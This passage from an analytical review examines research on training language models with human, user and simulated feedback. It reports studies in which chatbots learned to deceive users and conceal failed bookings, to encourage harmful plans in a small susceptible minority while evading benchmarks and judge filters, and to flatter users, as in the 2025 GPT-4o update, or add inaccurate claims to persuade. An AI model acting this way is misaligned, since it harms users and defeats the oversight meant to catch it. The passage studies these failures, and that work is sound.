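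The replication covers only one of the three runs, and no people took part in it. It therefore can't show how convincing people would have found the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the repairs. Training might have made the policy more accurate but also more convincing when it was wrong. Wen and colleagues' most striking figures are about wrong answers, and the repaired experiment has no equivalent.

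The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain the coding model.

### Was it an accident?

Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who describe the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, and that nobody had instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for deception as such. They argue that a reward that can be exploited does not make the exploitation intentional, since otherwise nearly all training would count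 as intentional. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

The point about intention is fair, but it doesn't make the experiment typical. The original paper said that earlier work had used rewards designed to be exploited, whereas it studied behaviour arising from "standard, innocuous practices". A reader would not guess from this that the reward model had to score answers about a story without being given the story.

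Wen and colleagues also defend leaving out the story as a way to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. The comparison is limited, because their evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, and before RLHF they judged 57% to 59% of answers correctly. The judges in the earlier study that supplied the task-specific training data didn't see the whole story either, but a tool showed them which quotations were genuine, and some heard a debate between two sides. The reward model had neither the tool nor a debate.

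The two groups disagree less about the underlying risk. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, though with ratings from users instead of paid annotators. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly the incentive affects ordinary RLHF.

### When being right pays

The critique changes the explanation for why people approved more wrong answers after training, but it does not challenge the measurements themselves. Suppose a correct answer earns *k* more reward than an equally persuasive wrong one, and the policy could raise its accuracy by *g*. Learning to be right then adds *kg* to the average reward. If either factor is zero, being right adds nothing, and the policy can only learn to persuade.

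In the original question-answering runs, *g* and *k* were both close to zero. The cut stories limited *g* to about 0.06, and a reward model without the story had almost no basis for a positive *k*. With full stories, accuracy rose by 0.23, and the reward model could check the argument against the text. Finding the right answer became a practical way to raise the reward, perhaps an easier one than inventing evidence.

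Providing more text wouldn't fix the programming reward, because a program that passes the two easiest tests gets the full reward whether or not it passes the other 32 or so. A correct program gets that reward too, but correcting a program that already passes the two tests doesn't increase it.

A hurried annotator with the story in front of her is somewhere between the two reward models. She can check a quotation in seconds, but not a conclusion that depends on the whole story. Training on her judgements should therefore discourage invented quotations more than wrong conclusions. A policy could still support a wrong conclusion with genuine quotations chosen to mislead, one of the tactics Wen and colleagues observed.

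## Ratings from users: simulated chatbots and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A baker who asks a chatbot for a report on whether to open a second shop has a reason to hope the answer is yes, but a paid annotator judging the report doesn't. When the baker clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, her rating depends partly on whether the report is sound and partly on whether it told her what she hoped to hear. She also knows things the annotator doesn't, such as what she meant by the question and whether last month's advice worked, so her rating isn't simply a worse version of the annotator's.

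In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why companies want to train on user ratings. Users supply them for free, satisfied users tend to use a product more, and a chatbot could learn to suit each person. A popular product can also collect millions of ratings.

A user rates a conversation she took part in, whereas an annotator usually judges someone else's. By the time she gives her rating, the chatbot has had several chances to affect her mood and beliefs. It may also change what she wants in the long run, though recommender systems illustrate that problem better. A model usually has no information about its annotators, as Williams and colleagues point out, but a user reveals a good deal about herself in her messages, and some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations. The model can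 use these cues to tailor its answers to her.

### Rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down

To find out what user ratings would teach a chatbot, Williams and colleagues trained one on ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all of their tests beforehand. Each round of training had four steps:

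1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose opening messages come from a stock of about 128,000 that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote for the experiment.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, the lowest-rated sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the researchers discard the rest.
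4. Training makes the replies from thumbs-up conversations more likely and those from thumbs-down conversations less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual answers marked good or bad, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings generally don't include the paired comparisons that standard RLHF uses.

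| Setting | What the simulated user does | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event; the booking tool always fails, out of the user's sight | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
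| Advice on an action | Asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and then decides | Having done it, because the designers made the experience pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the original safety training worked against harmful ones. In one transcript, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wonders about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot calls the plan clever. Three models of different sizes from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion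 parameters, also became considerably more harmful with training.

The settings differ in how much the chatbot had to infer about the user rating it. For bookings, always reporting success was enough, because the user couldn't see that the booking had failed. For political questions, the chatbot had to detect the user's leaning. The advice setting was the only one where a better rating depended on what the user did afterwards. The chatbot's reply influenced the user's decision, which changed their experience and therefore the next rating.

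### Two users in a hundred

In those runs, harmful replies could win the approval of every simulated user. This seems unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate an uncomfortable truth higher. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a group who rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user's background, as if it remembered earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

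Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were even smaller.

A developer would hardly notice this in the ratings. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement. When only the susceptible users get encouragement, the average is 8.02, so the developer would see an improvement of 0.1 and no sign of harm.

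Standard tests did not reliably detect this behaviour either. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxic-language benchmark on the trained models. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference, presumably because general tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and usually expect an attacker to have put it there, but here ordinary training on ratings created it.

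The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users from cues unrelated to gullibility. In a further experiment, the notes mentioned only which colour each user liked, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red even faster than it had learned from notes about users' character. In another version, the chatbot had no notes and all users began with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

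However, half of the users in these further experiments were susceptible, which makes targeting much easier. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than 6 in 11 to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, a cue has to be only 1.2 times as common among them as among the others to reach that level. If 2% are, it has to be about 59 times as common. The notes that named the trait outright could be that strong a cue, but a turn of phrase in a user's message probably couldn't. The 2% result therefore depends on how much information a chatbot has about its users, and is more plausible if the chatbot has a memory of past conversations.

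### Two repairs that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to preserve the chatbot's good behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have concluded that it had worked.

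They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of their bookings, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had made harm easier for GPT-4o-mini to detect in this setting by showing it the failed booking and explaining in its instructions that the user couldn't see the failure and that hiding an error counted as deception.

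The filter failed differently in therapy talk and political questions. There the judge recognised harmful replies well, and the conversations it let through were much milder than the chatbot's average output. But training on those borderline conversations was enough to make the chatbot consistently harmful. A veto changes the objective to pleasing the user without triggering the judge, and among the replies that pass, users still give the highest ratings to the most harmful ones.

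### How realistic the users were

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and in three of the four settings the rater was the same model as the untrained chatbot. The chatbot was therefore learning to write replies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct would rate highly when told to play a certain kind of person. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the set-up was unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and harmful actions that are reliably enjoyable. They wanted to show that training on user ratings can lead to manipulation, and they make no claim about how often it does.

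The chatbot study used simulated users because testing real ones would have been expensive and, with a chatbot that encourages addiction, would have raised ethical problems. It cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people. Critics have since found faults in that experiment's question-answering runs, which weakens the evidence, but its programming result still provides some support.

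The chatbot's explanations don't reveal much about its aims either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and often recommended manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. Other studies have found that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

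### The update that flattered everybody

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the new version was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. That post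 also said that OpenAI already used thumbs data in teaching its models, so the new part seems to have been the separate reward signal.

A modest change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the primary signal but 2 points more on users' thumbs ratings. If the thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.3 and the primary signal 0.7, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it scores 0.2 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery on every prompt of this kind.

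Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. The A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

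The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. If users' clicks favour agreement, training on them will make the model agree more, and the model will then score well in A/B tests. The testers were better placed to notice this because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles and had no personal stake in its answers.

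OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let volunteers try some models earlier, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which requires a way to measure it.

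OpenAI called its account of the cause an "early assessment". Neither post includes an ablation, in which OpenAI would have removed one change at a time, such as the thumbs signal, retrained the model, and measured how much of the sycophancy remained. OpenAI also didn't publish the weights, define the primary signal, or give the results of the A/B tests. The case is good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model while its users' ratings look favourable, but weaker evidence that thumbs data caused the sycophancy, although that is plausible.

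The update's flattery was easier to catch than the behaviour in the 2% experiment because it was widespread, so people who disliked it saw it too. If a chatbot flattered only the users who welcomed it, everyone who saw the flattery would be giving it a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and 2% of them would have been 10 million people.

### When optimisation increases agreement

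Researchers had linked sycophancy to human ratings well before the update. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this result but consider most of the evidence on RLHF's role observational. They worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic.

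Suppose a user's message contains a false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let *t* be the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. If *r* is an answer's reward, let *m*₁ be the average of e^(*tr*) over agreeing answers and *m*₀ the same average over corrections. With ideal optimisation, the share of answers that agree becomes

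*p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀).

Agreement therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer gets 1 point more than every correction, agreement rises to 54% at *t* = 1 and to 90% at *t* = 3. A model that already corrects the belief 99% of the time is much safer, since its agreement rises from 1% to only 2.7% at *t* = 1.

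Average rewards can be misleading when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while agreeing answers get 0, except for one in a hundred that gets 10. Corrections have a much higher average reward, and weak optimisation (*t* = 0.1) reduces agreement from 30% to 28%. At *t* = 1, however, the rare high-scoring answers become so common that agreement reaches 97%. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised model would wrongly expect stronger optimisation to reduce agreement further.

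The reward gap depends on how strongly people prefer an answer, as well as how often. For example, people might compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections, preferring the agreeing answer to nine of them by 60 to 40 but preferring the tenth correction by 99 to 1. Under the formula used for the robot hand's clips, each win puts the agreeing answer's reward ln 1.5, or 0.41, above the correction's, and the loss puts it ln 99, or 4.6, below. On average, the agreeing answer's reward is slightly lower than the corrections', even though it won nine of the ten comparisons. Annotators can therefore favour agreement most of the time without teaching it, provided they sometimes reject it decisively.

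Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. They used factual questions with a user's mistake added, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections did on the rest. Under best-of-*n* sampling, a larger *n* made a model more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second, so the effect of optimisation depends on the mix of prompts. In the one pair of models they compared, the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

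They suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. Chatbot users are in this position when they click thumbs up or down. They haven't tested the idea, but it would be fairly easy to check by having the author of each question and a stranger rate the same answers.

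Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)/*t*. In the first example above, this is 1 point, and it would leave the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before training. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and false beliefs during training, and a model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it.

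### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

The factual questions in that study have known answers, but many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends or partners, where nobody can look up who was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate flattering advice about such conflicts and how it affects them.

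In two of the three experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of the participants' actions.

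Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality in all three experiments. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. In the live chats, the quality advantage was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. A gap of this size could still matter in training because, by the calculation above, its effect also depends on how strong the optimisation is.

The approving replies made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live chats. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they thought less of the reply, but it influenced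 them just as much.

Some of this preference may be a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the experiments don't show how flattery would compare with a balanced answer. In the live chats, nobody else had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, so differences in who deserved blame can't explain the difference in willingness to apologise. All the participants were in the United States, and people in other cultures may respond differently.

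### Newer models

The same paper measured how often 11 chatbots endorse what users have done. On posts where the Reddit forum had found the writer at fault, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions 48% more than people did. Judging by the paper's graph, this seems to mean 48 percentage points above a human rate of 39%. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, both of which now have successors. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't comment directly on the findings but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

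Independent evidence on the newest models is limited and mixed. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. Nearly half of these weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users grew stronger.

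Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told a recent version that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. In a new conversation she claimed the opposite, and it replied "Broadly, yes". Both answers then gave reasons on each side, and a handful of prompts is weak evidence, but the method is sound. A developer can run thousands of such pairs and measure how much the answers change with the opinion stated. An ordinary user asks once, with her own opinion in the question, and rates the answer without seeing what ChatGPT would have said if she had claimed the opposite.

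## Persuasiveness as the target: political conversations and simulated audiences

OpenAI was trying to improve ChatGPT's answers when it released a model that flattered people. A campaign that sends a chatbot to talk to voters, by contrast, wants to change their minds, so the developer defines true quality as the chatbot's effect on the voter. Whether the chatbot tells the truth affects the score only if it affects how many people change their minds.

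### Rating an argument and being moved by it

A developer can measure persuasiveness by asking readers how convincing they found a message, which of two messages would win their vote, or what their opinion is before and after reading a message. These measures can favour different messages. Suppose a speech argues for higher rail subsidies. A supporter might rate it 9 out of 10 while their agreement rises from 90 to 91 out of 100, and an opponent might rate it 4 out of 10 while their agreement rises from 20 to 32. Optimising a system for ratings would favour speeches that please the supporter, while optimising it for changes of opinion would favour speeches that move the opponent.

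A reader's rating of an argument depends on what she thinks of it, while a change in her opinion depends on what she believes now and what would alter it, which may be something she dislikes or barely notices. Predicting the change also requires an estimate of what she would have said without the discussion. If people who discuss rail subsidies go from an average of 50 to 62, and similar people who chat about something else go from 50 to 52, the effect is 10 points, not 12. Researchers have to compare group averages because they can't observe this effect in a single person.

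### Choosing among twelve replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of its conversations' effect remained a month later.

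To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot used the best-of-*n* sampling described earlier, writing at least 12 possible replies and sending the one predicted to change the person's belief most. Burtell and Woodside (2023) had anticipated this method in *Artificial Influence*, comparing it to a team of speechwriters whose client picks the speech most likely to sway the audience.

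The reward model explicitly models the evaluator, but it doesn't need a model of the world, because a false reply that changes minds is as good a training example as a true one.

How much this selection helps depends on how much the replies differ. If their persuasive effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the predictions have a correlation of *ρ* with those effects, the reply with the highest predicted effect out of 12 beats an average one by about 1.63*ρσ*. Choosing among near-copies therefore gains almost nothing. The reward model added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open Llama 3.1 models, but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less.

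They also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this had no clear effect on persuasion. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that when someone changed their mind a great deal, the change may have depended more on the person than on the chatbot. Training on those conversations would then teach the models the chatbot's ordinary habits.

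### More claims, fewer of them true

The study compared these methods with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. A separate model with web access checked the chatbots' factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate overall. Several changes that increased persuasion also lowered the share of accurate claims.

| What changed | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
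|---|---|---|
| A reward model chose the replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama 3.1 imitated persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| The prompt asked for facts and evidence | +2.29 over a basic prompt, across models | −16 compared with other prompts, for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 replaced GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training, the training that follows a model's basic training on text. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in basic training would add only 1.59 points. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

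The researchers compared eight prompts, including ones that told the chatbot to tell stories, appeal to moral values or draw out the participant's own views. The prompt for facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Across prompts, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when asked for facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

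The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. The reward model led the Llama models to add just 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. It must also have selected better claims, or better ways of presenting them.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training looked most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of five.

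### How little a profile adds

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuades more when it tailors its arguments to each person, as many people worry it will. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and never more than 1 point with any method. They first gave models a participant's opinion and her reasons for it. In later experiments they added details such as age, education and party, and used this information to train the chatbots and the reward model.

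In the example of expert and lay readers, knowing the reader helped because the two groups preferred opposite answers. On these political issues, personal information added little, which suggests that much the same replies work best on most people. Most of the effect therefore came from a general model of what persuades people, and a campaign could get it without data on individual voters.

But even without personalisation, both the chatbot and the reward model could use what the participant had written during the conversation. The 0.43 points are the additional gain from giving them a profile. A small average gain can also hide a large effect on a few people who are very sensitive to tailoring. If personal information added 20 points for 2% of participants and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4. The experiment with simulated therapy users showed how much such a minority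 can matter.

### Champion debaters and paid canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant discussed one of ten UK policies with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI was one of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to provide information but not specially trained. The study again measured the AI's effect as the difference from a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

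| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | A persuasion tournament, in which they came near the top of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
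| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

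Slowing the AI down worked better. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Its lead therefore seems to come from volume rather than a finer understanding of the person. But the test changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

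The same test shows that an AI can be rated higher on one quality while changing fewer minds. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments 11.8 points weaker out of 100, and its persuasive effect also fell, but they rated it 7.5 points more human-like. A developer optimising for rated human-likeness would therefore have chosen the less persuasive version, whereas ratings of argument strength would have favoured the fast one.

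### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, the objective was to get people to donate. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Claude raised giving by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

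Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call this more than three times as effective. The ratio compares the increases, not the total amounts given. It is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

A system trained to change opinions wouldn't necessarily raise money, and predicting donations is a separate task from predicting changes of opinion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and conversations dense with information did less to make people act.

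The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations either. For a campaign months before an election, opinion straight after a conversation is itself only a proxy for opinion when people vote.

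The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, typically for 10 to 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. People who are already trusted, such as friends and doctors, might do better than the persuaders in the study, as might anyone speaking face to face. No one argued the other side during the conversation, as an opponent in a debate would.

### Winning over simulated customers, voters and readers

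The six commercial models had no training in persuasion beyond what their developers had given them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each read two versions and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to produce the version the majority chose.

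In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what each character would think of the two versions, which amounts to training an evaluator model directly. On a scale where a tie is 50%, models with text feedback did slightly better than models without it, by an average of 0.2 points in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media.

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misconduct. These are the results with text feedback:

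| Message | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | What the check looked for | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales pitch | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Campaign speech | Qwen | 53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Campaign speech | Llama | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1%, 6.4% |
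| Social media post | Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media post | Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic because they are relative. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's substantial increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49. The abstract also combines results from different training runs. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen without it.

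### Simulated readers and automatic graders

GPT-4o-mini picks the winner in this experiment while playing assigned characters, some of them fictional, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models won by similar or larger margins, and misrepresentation and populist language still increased. But some of the harms that came with winning depended on the audience. With this one, invented numbers in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

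El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated 55.9%. The choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, so they weren't independent, and the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests. The test also measured the pitches' appeal, not their honesty. If 2.6% of pitches contained a flagged misrepresentation, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have had one.

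The automatic checks have limits too. The disinformation check only looks for numbers in a message that are absent from its source. It catches a post that reports 80 deaths where the article reported 78, but it would miss an invented quotation and flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere. Human labels agreed with four of the five checks on 18 of 20 examples each, and with the fifth, for unsafe encouragement, on 16 of 20. When only 2% of messages are at fault, a check that wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces about as many false alarms as true ones.

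### Where the falsehoods come from

Optimising a system for persuasiveness could lead it to make false claims because they persuade better than true ones. It could also lead the system to adopt a tactic, such as making as many claims as it can, that produces falsehoods as a side effect. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one Llama model to use made-up information, which didn't make it more persuasive. The test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add claims.

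In *Moloch's Bargain*, deception cannot be the main reason for Llama's success with sales pitches, because too few pitches were flagged. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would explain only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. Some of the rest could come from exaggeration too vague for the check to catch, such as praise for "high-quality materials". By the same calculation, deception could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media posts.

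Still, optimising for persuasiveness can encourage inaccurate claims. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't know that the product description for a "silicone" watch case didn't mention silicone. Real people did little better in the 2026 study. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. If false claims work as well as true ones, training on the results won't reward a system for the effort of checking its facts.

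This account also explains why accuracy sometimes improved. When the training objective neither rewards nor penalises accuracy, accuracy can rise or fall depending on which tactics succeed. Llama's social media posts contained fewer invented numbers after training, and the models that imitated persuasive conversations became more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

### Putting accuracy into the score

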